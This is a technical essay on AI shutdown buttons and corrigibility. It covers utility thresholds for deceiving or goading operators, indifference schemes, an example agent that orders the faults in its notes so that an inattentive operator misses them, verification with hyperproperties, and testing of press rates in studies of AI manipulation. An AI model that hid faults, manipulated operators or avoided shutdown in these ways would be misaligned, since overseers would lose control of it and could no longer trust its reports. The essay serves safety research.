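
What an agent tries to do depends on its aims, and for an agent that maximises expected utility one can calculate when it has a reason to prevent a press. In the opening example, an honest action scored 10 without a press and led to a press half the time. A deceptive action scored 9 and led to a press one time in ten. Let c be the score for shutting down after a press:

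- Honesty is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c = 5 + 0.5c.
- Deception is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c = 8.1 + 0.1c.

Deception is worth more when 3.1 > 0.4c, which means when c is below 7.75. This is a case of the first theorem of Soares and colleagues, who prove that such a threshold always exists. Their formula is

threshold = v − (q/δ) × χ,

where v is the deceptive action's score without a press (9), q is the chance of no press after the honest action (0.5), δ is the amount by which deception raises that chance (0.4), and χ is the cost of deceiving (1). The result is again 9 − 1.25 = 7.75.

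The second theorem covers the opposite case, in which the agent goads the programmers into pressing the button. Goading works nine times in ten. The agent scores c if they press and 9 if they don't, so the expected score from goading is 0.9 + 0.9c. This exceeds the expected score from honesty when c is above 10.25. The agent is honest if c lies between 7.75 and 10.25.

This safe range exists only because the act of manipulation itself lowers the agent's score. If deceiving and goading each lowered it by 0.1 instead of 1, the range would shrink to between 9.775 and 10.025. If they didn't lower it at all, only c = 10 would remove the incentive. An agent that gets better at manipulation may well lose less by it, so a shutdown score that once removed the incentive can stop doing so.

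Thornley's First Theorem covers the case with no cost, and it does not assume that the agent maximises a utility function. It has six conditions:

1. The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
2. The agent thinks at least one step ahead.
3. It does not care in itself whether it tried to manipulate the button.
4. It does not care about shifts of probability between things it is indifferent between.
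5. Its preferences are transitive.
6. It prefers better chances of whatever it prefers.

In a shutdown-influencing state, such an agent treats Leave, Prevent and Cause as gambles over the same two outcomes with different probabilities. If it prefers one outcome, it reliably chooses the action that makes that outcome most likely.

A patient agent may try to prevent shutdown even if it must give up something it values. In an example from Thornley's Third Theorem, an agent wants to discover facts and would rather discover 101 at the second step than 50 at the first. Under the theorem's conditions, it would give up those 50 facts to prevent a shutdown at the second step. An agent will give up more the more patient it is, but making it impatient would also make it less useful.

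Thorstad objects that the First Theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. Thorstad's dog prefers to eat something disgusting it finds on a walk, but prefers to drop it when told to. Likewise, a request to shut down is evidence that continuing would be dangerous, and an agent that takes the request seriously may now prefer to be off. An agent that respects people's wishes will also care whether it defied the request, contrary to the third condition. This is a good reply where the human has already asked, but it has less force against an agent like Switch, which writes its note before the operator has any reason to ask and so never receives the evidence that might change its preference.

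The incentive calculation also does not identify manipulation. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that puts extra effort into making a new subagent obey shutdown commands, which helps convince the programmers that the agent itself is safe. If the extra effort lowers its score from 10 to 9 and the chance of a button press from 0.5 to 0.1, the threshold is again 7.75. This agent has the same incentive as the deceiver, but the programmers have good reason to welcome what it does.

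### Removing the incentive

Utility indifference, the compensation scheme that Soares and colleagues examined, makes a press worth as much, on average, as the agent could expect without one. In the example, the honest action is then worth 10 and the deceptive action 9, with or without a press. The chance of a press therefore doesn't affect the comparison, and the agent is honest. It will not give up any utility merely to change that chance.

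The weak point is the phrase "if no press came". An agent can change *which* cases those are, as the agent with the button-pressing arm did. The same thing can happen with notes. Suppose that an agent's score counts faulty work as 10 and sound work as 4, perhaps because the fault is a shortcut that inflates the score. Half of all work is faulty, and the operator reads only the first line. Ignoring a tiny chance of accidental presses, the two layouts compare as follows:

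- If the agent lists faults first, the operator presses whenever there is a fault. The cases without a press are all sound, so this layout is worth 4.
- If it lists them last, the operator never presses. The cases without a press are a mixture, so this layout is worth 7.

The agent hides its faults. If its score had counted sound work as 10 and faulty work as 4, the same reasoning would have led it to list faults first, for a value of 10 instead of 7. So under this scheme the agent reports faults openly when its score is right and hides them when the score is wrong, and the programmers want a button because the score may be wrong.

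Causal indifference avoids this by using interventions. As Carey and Everitt present it, the agent adds two expected scores, its normal score when an intervention sets the request to "continue" and its shutdown score when an intervention sets the request to "shut down". The layout cannot change which work falls into either case, so both layouts are worth 7 in the first term and the agent has no reason to prefer either.

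Causal indifference also gives the agent a reason to stay able to obey, which utility indifference does not. Soares and colleagues describe a utility-indifferent agent that writes control software for heavy machinery and will not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machines respond to the button. A causally indifferent agent would accept some inconvenience, because it plans for a world in which the request comes. But it might still use Switch's layouts for some other reason.

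### Same runs, different aims

Such an agent would have the same influence as one trying to avoid a press. Compare Switch with a fifth program, Seeker, which has information about which line its operator reads. Seeker puts any fault on that line if its own task is finished, and on the line the operator skips if it is not. If the operator reads only the first line, and the states record only f, g, the note, the button and whether the agent is active, Seeker and Switch have the same four runs. But the programmer of Switch may have had a mundane reason for its layouts, such as a habit of adding late findings to the bottom of the page.

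A system is defined by its set of runs, so two programs with the same runs share every hyperproperty, as Last did with and without its halting routine. They also satisfy the same formulas in the logic of Clarkson and colleagues, since a program satisfies a formula exactly when its set of runs does. So if Seeker and Switch have the same runs but only Seeker tries to prevent a press, "does not try" is not a hyperproperty of these systems.

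Switch and Seeker behave differently when the operator changes. Suppose the work is faulty and the operator reads only the last line. Switch with an unfinished task still puts the fault last, and the operator shuts it down. Seeker moves the fault to the first line and keeps running. This fits Thornley's use of "preference" in the 2025 paper, where an agent prefers X to Y if and only if it would reliably choose X when offered the two. If trying is likewise a pattern of choices across situations, then "does not try" becomes a hyperproperty of a larger system that contains the program's runs with many operators.

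The other way to separate the programs is to include the agent's deliberation in the state. Soares and colleagues hold that code that searches for ways to harm the programmers seems dangerous even if the search is expected to fail. Once the state records such searches, "the agent never searches for a note that avoids a press" is a trace property, and a single log can show a violation.

But we may want to let an agent predict its operator's reactions, for instance to write clearly. A weaker requirement is that its predictions about the button don't affect the note. This is also noninterference, with the prediction replacing g and the note replacing the button. Seeker fails this requirement and Switch passes it. Seeker would fail even if it had misjudged an operator who actually read every line, so the requirement also catches attempts to manipulate that have no influence.

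These requirements suit a program whose variables have known meanings. In a neural network, researchers must first find out which internal activity amounts to a prediction or a search. An agent's explanations are of limited help. Biyani and colleagues analysed the reasons agents gave for not complying with shutdown requests, which included putting the task first. Such reasons are evidence about an agent's aims, but they are also outputs of the agent, like the notes in the example.

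Carey and Everitt define shutdown instructability by behaviour and its consequences for similar reasons. They acknowledge that Soares and colleagues' idea of corrigibility is partly about intentions, and that definitions based on intent have some intuitive appeal. A behavioural definition is easier to test, because the tester doesn't need access to the agent's internals or have to assume that it maximises utility. With such a definition, however, Switch and Seeker look identical until someone changes the operator.

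### Whether causing a press is also a fault

Button noninterference forbids an agent with an unfinished task from preventing a press or causing one. Someone who objects only to prevention can take g = 0, where the agent has nothing left to finish, as the standard case. Then whenever the button is down in a run with g = 0, it must also be down at the same step in every run with g = 1 and the same f. Switch fails this requirement too, but a reversed Switch, which lists faults first only when its task is unfinished, passes. The one-sided requirement still compares runs, and the earlier proof with First and Last shows that it is not a trace property either.

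Thornley counts causing a button press as a fault because, like preventing one, it challenges human control of the button. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent that strongly wants the button pressed but cannot reach it might deliberately do harm to convince the programmers to press it. Thornley adds in the 2025 paper that an agent that seeks shutdown is unlikely to be very useful.

Thorstad drops the ban for the sake of agents heading for catastrophe. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, go much further and propose building AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. Its designers would put obstacles in the way and remove them in return for useful work. They could, for example, lock the button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open. An AI that learned to hack would then switch itself off, so the button would serve as a tripwire. Goldstein and Robinson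 think the danger of manipulation is not so serious, partly because people who notice such an AI trying to overpower them can simply let it shut down, but this depends on their noticing in time. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, explores a similar proposal and warns that an AI might do great damage on the way to its own shutdown.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) takes an intermediate position, that the agent should not block a shutdown the human wants or cause one the human doesn't want. By this standard, First does nothing wrong when it reports a fault to an operator who wants faulty agents switched off, even though its report causes the button press.

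The list of permitted reasons treats First similarly, and it also rules out an agent that frightens its operator into pressing the button when its private setting makes shutdown attractive. It does not rule out the harmful acts that worry Soares and colleagues, so a designer who fears sabotage has to forbid it directly. An agent that spoils its work to be switched off gives its operator a legitimate reason to press the button, and the list therefore allows two runs that differ in the damage to differ in whether the operator presses it.

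## What a proof over pairs of runs establishes

Button noninterference and the version with a list of permitted reasons both compare two runs of a program, but most verification tools check one run at a time. Self-composition makes these tools usable by running two copies of a program and treating the pair as one run. Doubling Switch gave eight pairs of runs with the same f, and the assertion that the buttons agree failed on two of them. Listing the pairs works for Switch, but most programs have far too many, so someone has to prove the assertion from the code, as with the halting deadline.

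### Two copies as one program

Clarkson and Schneider take the construction from Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk. In its sequential form, the program runs to the end, and then a copy runs in which every variable has a new, primed name. For Switch and the operator who reads only the first line, the combined program is:

1. Set *note* to "no fault" if f = 0, to "fault first" if f = 1 and g = 0, and to "fault last" if f = 1 and g = 1.
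2. Set b to 1 if *note* is "fault first", and otherwise to 0.
3. Set *note′* from f′ and g′ by the same rule.
4. Set b′ from *note′* by the same rule.
5. Check that if f = f′, then b = b′.

The last line is an ordinary assertion about one execution, so a tool that handles only single runs can check it. Terauchi and Aiken showed that the method works for any property that two finite runs can refute, though their definition covers only terminating runs of deterministic programs.

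That restriction would be serious for a shutdown button. Suppose the combined program also includes the agent's later work, which goes on forever unless someone presses the button. In both pairs that count against Switch, only one copy gets a press. The other copy never finishes, so the execution never reaches the final check, and a tool that considers only completed executions would pass Switch.

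Running the copies in parallel avoids this. Both advance one step at a time, and the tool compares the buttons after every step. Clarkson and Schneider define the general version, S^k, as the system whose states are lists of k states, one from each of k runs of S. They prove (Theorem 2) that for every system S and every k-safety hyperproperty **K**, there is a safety property K such that S satisfies **K** exactly when S^k satisfies K.

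A combined run is bad if its k component runs begin with a set of finite prefixes that no system satisfying the hyperproperty can contain. K is the set of combined runs that are not bad.

1. If S violates **K**, at most k finite prefixes prove it, and each of them begins some run of S. Placing those runs side by side, with repeats if there are fewer than k, gives a bad run of S^k.
2. If S^k has a bad run, its components are runs of S, and their prefixes prove that S violates **K**.

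A bad run is recognisable after finitely many steps and nothing later can repair it, so K is a safety property. Clarkson and Schneider conclude that invariance arguments are as complete for k-safety as they are for safety. Roughly, if the hyperproperty holds, a suitable invariant exists, and the difficulty is finding it and proving the necessary facts about the program's data. The theorem covers button noninterference, which needs only two copies of the program, but it does not cover all of hypersafety. Clarkson and Schneider's counterexample is the requirement that a system never reveal all k shares of a secret, whatever k is, because no fixed number of copies is enough to check it.

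### An invariant for pairs

Suppose First sends a note every week, forever, and f now records which weeks' work has a fault. The operator remembers the first line of every note and may press the button after any of them, by some fixed rule. The agent's private data, g, can be anything and can change each week. Nobody can list all these runs, but a short proof covers every pair of them.

The assertion "the buttons agree" is too weak to survive a step-by-step check. Two buttons may both be up while one operator remembers something alarming and is about to press. The check succeeds with a stronger assertion, that the operators have the same memories and the buttons have the same position:

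1. At the start, neither operator remembers anything and both buttons are up.
2. When the agents do private work, no memory or button changes.
3. When the agents send their notes, the first lines are the same, because First computes them from f alone. Both operators add the same line to their memories.
4. When the operators decide, they apply the same rule to the same memories, so either both press or neither does.

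The proof doesn't use the operator's rule, so it covers every operator who sees only first lines. If Switch replaces First, the proof fails at the step where the agents send their notes, because the first lines can differ. It works again if the operator reads each note to the end and remembers only which faults it reported.

The argument also assumes that the two copies send their notes at the same moment. If an agent with an unfinished task takes one extra step to write, the copies fall out of step, and the buttons may differ for a moment even though no operator has noticed the delay. *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (Macedo and Pacheco, 2025) handles a similar problem by comparing only runs whose visible events line up, with any number of hidden events in between. Full freedom to align runs makes checking harder, and for one logic that lets runs proceed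 at different speeds, checking is undecidable in general (Pacheco, 2026, *OmegaHyper*).

### The cost of "for all" and "there exists"

A HyperLTL formula starts with quantifiers over runs. The rest is a formula of linear-time temporal logic in which each statement carries the name of the run it is about, and the temporal operators move along all the runs together. Button noninterference has a formula of this kind, in which b means "the button is down". So does the condition that allows permitted influence. With l for a listed reason, such as a fault remaining in the work, it becomes

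∀π ∀π′. (f_π ↔ f_π′) → ((b_π ↔ b_π′) **W** ¬(l_π ↔ l_π′)).

**W** means "weak until". The buttons must agree at every step before the runs first differ in l, and forever if they never do.

Some operator models call for "there exists" as well. Suppose a model says only that an operator who reads about a fault may or may not press. Two runs with the same f and the same g can then have different presses, so First fails button noninterference through no fault of its own. A weaker condition asks whether the same button history is possible for the other value of g:

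∀π ∃π′. (f_π ↔ f_π′) ∧ ¬(g_π ↔ g_π′) ∧ **G** (b_π ↔ b_π′).

First passes, but so would a program that made a press rare, though still possible, when g = 1. Zdancewic and Myers raised the same objection to possibility requirements for secrets.

Switching from "for all" to "there exists" also makes checking harder. To refute a formula with only "for all", a tool searches the combined system for one bad run. To check the weaker condition, the basic algorithm builds an automaton that accepts every run that has a suitable partner, then looks for a run of the system that the automaton rejects. This search requires the automaton's complement, which can be exponentially larger.

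Finkbeiner gives the complexity of the search in terms of the number of states in the system. If all the quantifiers are of one kind, the search needs only logarithmic memory, roughly enough to keep track of a fixed number of states at once. With one alternation, it needs polynomial memory, and each further alternation adds an exponential to the bound. Systems without loops are easier to check. If the runs form a tree, as they do in the four-run examples, logarithmic memory is enough for any number of alternations.

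These figures can be misleading, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. A model with 30 yes-or-no variables can have about a billion states, and two copies can have about 10^18 pairs of states. Clarkson and colleagues, who introduced HyperLTL, built a prototype whose resource use grew exponentially with the size of the program and doubly exponentially with the size of the formula. They called it impractical for real-world programs.

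### What current tools can check

Engineers can use ordinary hardware model checkers for formulas whose only quantifier is "for all". MCHyper, as Finkbeiner describes it, makes k copies of a circuit and adds a small monitoring circuit that detects violations. A standard tool then checks the combined circuit.

Macedo and Pacheco added quantifiers over runs to Alloy, a language in which engineers describe a design before writing the code. They tested the extension on a conference system in which reviewers submit recommendations and an editor decides which articles to accept. Noninterference here means that the decisions on a reviewer's own articles depend only on information the reviewer can see. On a laptop, the tool proved this in 61.7 seconds for three reviewers and two articles. Generalized noninterference, which requires certain further runs to exist, took 4.8 seconds to check with two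 reviewers and two articles. With a third reviewer, the check exceeded the 200-second limit.

Finding a violation is often easier than proving that there is none. Macedo and Pacheco also modelled SNARK, a queue that several processes share. Its original design had a subtle bug, which a search through runs of limited length found in 19.3 seconds. The same search took 5.5 hours on the corrected design and could not rule out a violation in a longer run.

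Pacheco's OmegaHyper, published in November 2026, checks systems state by state and can prove formulas with any pattern of quantifiers, provided the system is finite. Pacheco compared it with other tools on 120 problems, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It solved all but one of the problems that either of two earlier state-by-state tools could solve, and 22 that neither could. In one of Pacheco's examples, a program with a three-bit secret PIN has 9,342 states when all are listed. OmegaHyper reduces them to 731 by handling some variables symbolically, and then to 606 by merging equivalent states.

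An agent built on a large language model is far too big for this treatment, but some proofs need no facts about the network's weights and so work for a network of any size. Suppose the surrounding software gives the network f, and never g, when asking for a note. Let N be the function that the network computes. Both copies of the agent apply N to the same input, so both get the same note, whatever N is. If the network chooses words at random, both copies must use the same random numbers, which then count as an outside circumstance like f.

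It is hard to keep the report from depending on g, because a language model often writes its report in the same session as its work, with its plans and unfinished tasks still in the text it reads. A separate session for reports would help, but it would need an account of the work that doesn't depend on g either. If the agent writes that account, g could still affect the report through it.

### Finite models and unrestricted programs

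A proof about a finite model covers only what the model includes. If Alloy finds that noninterference holds for up to three reviewers and three articles, the result doesn't show that it holds for four reviewers. A separate argument may show that larger cases introduce no new violations, but Alloy doesn't supply one.

Leaving out detail can also hide manipulation. Suppose a modeller records which statements a note contains but not their order. "Fault first" and "fault last" become the same note, and Switch passes. The model cannot represent an operator who reads only the first line. A more cautious modeller would let the operator respond either way to the merged note. Then Switch fails, but so does First, because the model no longer contains the difference between them.

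No algorithm can decide for every program whether it satisfies button noninterference. For example, an agent might list faults first while it searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and adopt Switch's layouts if it finds one. If the operator reads only the first line and the supply of faulty work is endless, this agent satisfies button noninterference exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. An algorithm that could settle every case like this would also solve the halting problem, which asks whether an arbitrary program eventually stops and is known to be undecidable.

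*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) adapts the Goldbach example from the same line of reasoning about AI agents that submit code to a gatekeeper. One of its rules, which is close to button noninterference, requires a program that receives a secret bit to publish the same sequence of values whichever bit it gets. No procedure can confirm every program that obeys this rule, and none can confirm every program that breaks it. Some violations can't be confirmed because the rule ignores timing, so a run that has published less than the other may just be slow.

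Button noninterference compares the buttons at every step, which makes violations easier to detect. If the operator model is computable, running the program with each setting until the buttons differ will eventually reveal any violation. There is still no general test for compliance, and the same is true of Pérez-Acle's simpler rule that a program must never perform a forbidden action.

A time limit makes all these questions decidable, since a checker can run the program until time is up. But Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must take nearly the whole limit on some programs. Those programs are built to be hard to check, and such cases were not typical in simulations with 2.2 million random programs. An engineer can also refuse any program that comes without a proof, but this will exclude some harmless programs.

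Refusal does not help once an attacker has altered a running agent. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) shows that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary hacked agent will ever violate corrigibility. For a finite horizon, the paper describes a "decidable island" where a randomised procedure can certify safety in polynomial time. Whether a finite horizon is enough depends on how soon someone will check the agent again.

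### A valid proof about the wrong operator

Even a complete proof about a small program depends on its operator model. The table shows Switch's eight pairs of runs with two operators. One reads only the first line of the note, and the other reads the whole note and presses the button for any fault.

| f in both copies | g in the two copies | Presses, first line only | Presses, whole note |
|---|---|---|---|
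| 0 | any of four combinations | neither copy | neither copy |
| 1 | 0 and 0 | both | both |
| 1 | 0 and 1 | only the copy with g = 0 | both |
| 1 | 1 and 0 | only the copy with g = 0 | both |
| 1 | 1 and 1 | neither copy | both |

If the operator reads everything, the buttons agree in all eight pairs, and the proof that Switch satisfies button noninterference is correct. The proof does not cover an operator who stops after the first line. If a company verifies Switch assuming the first kind of operator and then hires the second, the agent will steer its operator even though the proof is valid. Checking the proof would not reveal the mistake, which is in the assumption about the operator.

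Macedo and Pacheco's conference system depends on a person in the same way. Their model leaves open how the editor decides, and they try three versions of the editor with the same reviewing software. If the editor always follows the most favourable recommendation for an article, both noninterference and generalized noninterference hold. If the editor may follow any recommendation for that article, noninterference fails but generalized noninterference still holds. If the editor may also follow recommendations made for other articles, both fail.

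A single assumption about the environment can matter just as much. Pacheco's example program compares its secret PIN with a number that only decreases. If the two ever match, the final result reveals something about the PIN. The program violates its secrecy requirement if the number can start anywhere. If one line in the model restricts the number to start below the PIN, the two never match and the requirement holds.

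### World models with people in them

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes building safety cases around such models. It uses a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. For the shutdown button, the world model would include the operator model, and the specification would include button noninterference.

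A proof covers cases that nobody thought to test. A tester who always ran Switch with g = 1 would never see a violation, but an attempted proof would fail at the line where the code reads g. Writing a proof also forces people to state what they assume about operators. Any safety argument about manipulation relies on such assumptions, and critics can find them more easily when they are written down.

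The obvious objection is that nobody has an adequate mathematical model of a human operator. People get tired, trust some colleagues more than others, and change their habits. Engineers already use imperfect models of brakes and bridges, but model errors matter more here because an agent that searches for ways to avoid a button press may find exactly the notes for which the operator model is wrong.

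One reply is that a proof can avoid needing a full model of a person by covering a class of operators, such as everyone who ignores the order of the lines in a note. Experiments can test whether real operators belong to that class.

Engineers can also make the assumption true by design. Suppose a short program receives each note and forwards only an alphabetical list of faults. Both of Switch's layouts then produce the same list, so Switch passes with every operator who sees nothing else from the agent. Engineers then mostly need to check the connections between the agent and the operator, which are easier to inspect than how operators read notes. This works for notes in a fixed format. If the agent writes free prose, the program has to determine what each passage reports, which may take another language model with its own weaknesses.

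Another reply is to bound the effect of errors in the operator model. Suppose a program satisfies button noninterference with a deterministic operator model, and the real operator departs from the model with probability at most ε at each note, whatever the note says and whatever came before. The probability of any departure within T notes is then at most Tε, so the probability that the operator has pressed the button by then differs between two private settings by at most Tε. If ε is 1%, the difference is at most 10 percentage points after ten notes, but after a hundred notes the bound no longer rules out any difference.

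The bound has to hold "whatever the note says", including for the worst note the agent is able to write. Suppose operators read every note to the end unless it is longer than a page, and 1% of the notes in a trial are that long. The model looks 99% accurate, but an agent that writes a long note whenever g = 1 will meet the exception every time it matters. Most trials measure an average error rate, which does not limit what such an agent can do.

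Nayebi's guarantees have a similar structure. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five scores, with weights that put deference to the human, access to the off-switch, truthfulness and caution ahead of the task. In the single-step case, the probability of a safety failure is at most C(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model). Here ε_ctrl measures how far the agent's planning falls short of the optimum, ε_model is again a worst case, the largest error in the learned scores in any possible history, and C depends on the margins between the weights. With C = 6 and both errors at 0.001, the bound is 3%.

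However, the bound covers only the failures that the theorem lists, which include lying, and Switch never lies. Nayebi's truthfulness score depends only on whether each of the agent's messages is true, not on the order of the messages, so all of Switch's notes receive the full score. Once the safety scores are satisfied, the agent maximises its task score, which can depend on whether the human lets it continue. If two arrangements of true statements lead to different decisions, the agent therefore has a reason to choose the one that gives it the higher task score, unless the caution score happens to distinguish them.

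Nayebi also proves that the human benefits on average, or at least isn't worse off, but only by assuming that the human is vigilant in Carey and Everitt's sense. Stating the assumption is useful because an operator's employer then knows what to train for and what to investigate after an accident. But stating it doesn't make the operator vigilant, and vigilance depends partly on what the agent does. After fifty weeks of faultless work and tidy notes from the agent, a careful operator may start reading only the first line of each note. An operator model can include this change only if it describes responses to whole histories rather than to one note at a time, and experimenters then have to find out how people read the fifty-first note.

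## Testing and monitoring when operators act by chance

An operator may press the shutdown button after one note but not after an identical note a week later, because the phone rang or they slept badly. Button noninterference then fails even for First, unless such influences count as outside circumstances, like f. In practice, nobody records most of what influences an operator, so a tester has to compare how often operators press the button.

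### Press rates

For a given f, let p₁ be the probability of a press when the operator works with the agent, and p₂ the probability when the operator works with the baseline, which may be another program or the same agent with a different private setting.

- **Probabilistic non-influence:** for every f, p₁ and p₂ differ by at most ε.

If ε is 0, the two probabilities must be equal. If timing matters, the condition should hold at each step for the probability that the button has been pressed by then. Holtman's factory agent lobbied to delay a press that still happened, so comparing only final outcomes would not have revealed its influence.

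Suppose an operator presses the shutdown button for one in ten of the faults they read about. They always read the first line of a note but reach the last line only 40% of the time. When Switch has finished its own task, it lists faults first, and the operator presses for 10% of faulty work. When its task is unfinished, it lists faults last, and the rate falls to 0.4 × 10% = 4%. Switch therefore satisfies the condition if ε is 0.1 and violates it if ε is 0.05.

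The right ε depends on how common presses are. If the same operator pressed for only one fault in a thousand, the two rates would be 0.1% and 0.04%. With ε at 0.01, even an agent that prevented every press would pass. A limit on the ratio of the two rates would catch that agent.

The words "for every f" also matter, because a comparison of overall press rates can miss manipulation. Suppose half of all work is faulty, and an agent makes presses six percentage points less likely for faulty work and six points more likely for sound work. The overall press rate stays the same, even though the agent has shifted presses away from the faulty work that needs them.

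### Why outcomes alone cannot refute the claim

A single run shows whether the button was pressed, but the press rate depends on all of a system's runs and how likely each one is. Computer scientists therefore call requirements of this kind probabilistic hyperproperties. Finkbeiner lists PHL, HyperPCTL and HyperPCTL* as logics for writing them. PHL extends HyperLTL to Markov decision processes, which model systems where some steps are random and others are chosen.

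Under Clarkson and Schneider's definition of probabilistic noninterference, two starting states that look alike to the public observer must give every publicly visible history the same probability. For the button, two starting states with the same f must give each finite button history the same probability, whatever their values of g.

They show that this is a hypersafety property if the system has finitely many states, which means that some finite set of finite runs can refute it. But their states can include a record of how likely each next state is. A finite set of Switch's runs would then contain the operator's 40% chance of reading to the end and 10% chance of pressing, which is enough to work out that the press rates differ. With infinitely many states, a finite set of runs may leave out some of the ways to reach a press, and including them could make the rates equal.

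Someone who watches real operators sees only what they do, not how likely they were to do it. Suppose operators press the button in 28 of 280 runs when Switch's task is finished and in 11 of 280 runs when it is unfinished. If the true rate were 7% in both cases, a gap at least this large would still occur in about one trial in 200. More runs can make a coincidence less likely, but they can't rule it out as long as the operator sometimes presses and sometimes doesn't. A single press, however, refutes the claim that an operator *never* presses.

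With this operator, the pair of runs that showed Switch's violation earlier is no longer enough to show it. Two runs of First on faulty work have different outcomes 18% of the time, so a disagreement between two runs is weak evidence against either program.

### How many runs a test needs

A statistical test accepts two risks of error. At 5% significance, it reports a difference in one trial in twenty when there is none. With 80% power, it detects a real difference of the specified size in four trials out of five. For two equal groups of independent runs, the usual approximation for the number of runs in each group is

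n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For press rates of 0.10 and 0.04, the sum in square brackets is 0.09 + 0.0384 = 0.1284, and the squared difference is 0.0036. The result is about 280 runs per group, or 560 in all.

If both rates are a hundred times smaller, the sum in brackets falls by a factor of roughly 100, to about 0.0014. But the squared difference falls by a factor of 10,000, so the test needs about 30,500 runs per group.

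| Press rates | Runs per group | Expected presses in the two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.20 | 36 | 18 and 7 |
| 0.10 and 0.04 | 280 | 28 and 11 |
| 0.01 and 0.004 | 3,030 | 30 and 12 |
| 0.001 and 0.0004 | 30,500 | 31 and 12 |

In the last three rows, the tester needs about forty presses in total, however long they take to collect. The tester could collect them sooner by planting serious faults, so that operators press more often. If planted faults raised the press rates to 0.50 and 0.20, the tester would need 36 runs per group. However, the result would apply to serious faults, and an agent that recognised them as planted might behave differently.

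Showing that an agent has little influence takes more runs than detecting a large influence. Suppose the trial with 280 runs per group ends with 28 presses in each. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in rates is then about five percentage points either way, so the agent may still be preventing up to half of the presses. Narrowing the interval to one point either way would take about 6,900 runs per group. Reaching this precision separately for each of ten kinds of work would take ten times as many.

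### People cannot be reset

Clarkson and Schneider's observer can reset a program between executions, but the system here includes a person. An operator who discovers one of Switch's buried faults may read every later note to the end. Restarting the agent does not erase the operator's memory of that discovery, so the operator may behave differently in the second run.

A tester also cannot repeat a run with the same noise and change only the note's layout, because the tester cannot hold a human operator's tiredness and distractions fixed. A computer simulation can reuse its random numbers, but with a person the tester sees whether they press the button under one layout and never learns what they would have done under the other.

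Testers can avoid part of this problem by randomly assigning each operator to an agent with an unfinished task or to one that has finished. The two groups then differ only by chance, so the difference in press rates is an estimate of the agent's average influence.

The difference in press rates does not determine how many operators the agent influenced. If 10% press in one group and 4% in the other, the agent's setting might affect the decisions of only 6% of operators, all in the same direction, or as many as 14%, if no operator would press in both conditions. The average difference can be zero even when the setting influences decisions in both directions, as with the operator who tossed a coin to decide which line to read.

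The sample-size formula also assumes that runs are independent, which is untrue if the same person supplies many of them, because some people press readily and others hardly ever do. If each operator reads 28 notes under one setting and the correlation between one operator's decisions is 0.1, the trial needs 1 + 27 × 0.1 = 3.7 times as many runs. Instead of 280 runs per group, it needs about 1,040, from 37 operators.

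The tester could give each operator notes under both settings, in random order, which removes much of the variation between people. But then what an operator learns from one kind of note carries over to the other. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, found weak evidence of such an order effect (P = 0.06). In decisions about emotional problems, people tended to make more harmful choices as they moved through the scenarios.

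### Simulated operators

A language model can play the operator instead of a person. The tester can erase its memory, restart it with the same random numbers and run it 30,500 times, so simulated operators are good for finding candidate violations. If a simulated operator presses less often when g = 1, the tester can compare the two sets of notes to see what changed.

But the press rates come from the simulation, and simulated people can also distort the agent's behavior. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) compared real conversations with synthetic ones and found that the model used manipulative tactics more often in the synthetic ones. They attribute this to differences in how real and simulated participants interact with the model.

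It may be best to use simulated people to sample what an agent does and real people to measure the effect. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) did this in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. To sample the apps' behavior, they had GPT-4o chat with six companion apps and collected the replies to 1,200 farewells. In 37% of the replies, the app used an emotional tactic to prolong the conversation, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss.

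In experiments with 3,300 American adults, manipulative replies increased engagement after a goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger explained the effect better than enjoyment did.

A goodbye is probably the closest everyday equivalent to a shutdown request, but in three sets of earlier conversations, only 11.5% to 23.2% contained a goodbye. An audit that starts with a goodbye therefore covers only people who have announced that they are leaving. It cannot detect an app that keeps people from wanting to leave, which is the kind of influence Switch has.

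### Trials of influence on people

Sabour and colleagues measured influence on decisions directly by randomly assigning 233 people to one of three AI assistants. One was neutral, one had a hidden aim of steering people towards a harmful option, and one had the same kind of aim plus a set of established psychological tactics. Each participant worked through three hypothetical scenarios, either financial or emotional, each with one good option and three harmful ones.

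In the emotional scenarios, people shifted to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the simpler manipulative assistant, 41.5% with the one that had tactics, and 12.8% with the neutral assistant. In the financial scenarios, the rate was about 60% for both manipulative assistants. For the neutral assistant, the paper reports 35.8% in the abstract and 28.3% in the results, both well below 60%.

Effects this large are easy to detect. By the formula above, telling 42.3% from 12.8% takes only about 32 independent decisions per group. The trial is good evidence that an assistant with a hidden aim can change many decisions, but a trial of the same size would almost certainly be too small to detect an agent that cut the rate of button presses from 0.1% to 0.04%.

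Asking operators whether the agent steered them would not supply the missing evidence. At least three-quarters of the participants given a manipulative assistant called it helpful. In the emotional scenarios, fewer than 10% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, though the researchers did not ask about this directly.

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. About a third of the participants read a fixed set of cards that favored one side. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of persuading them. The researchers told the model to use particular manipulative tactics in one condition, while in the other they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone.

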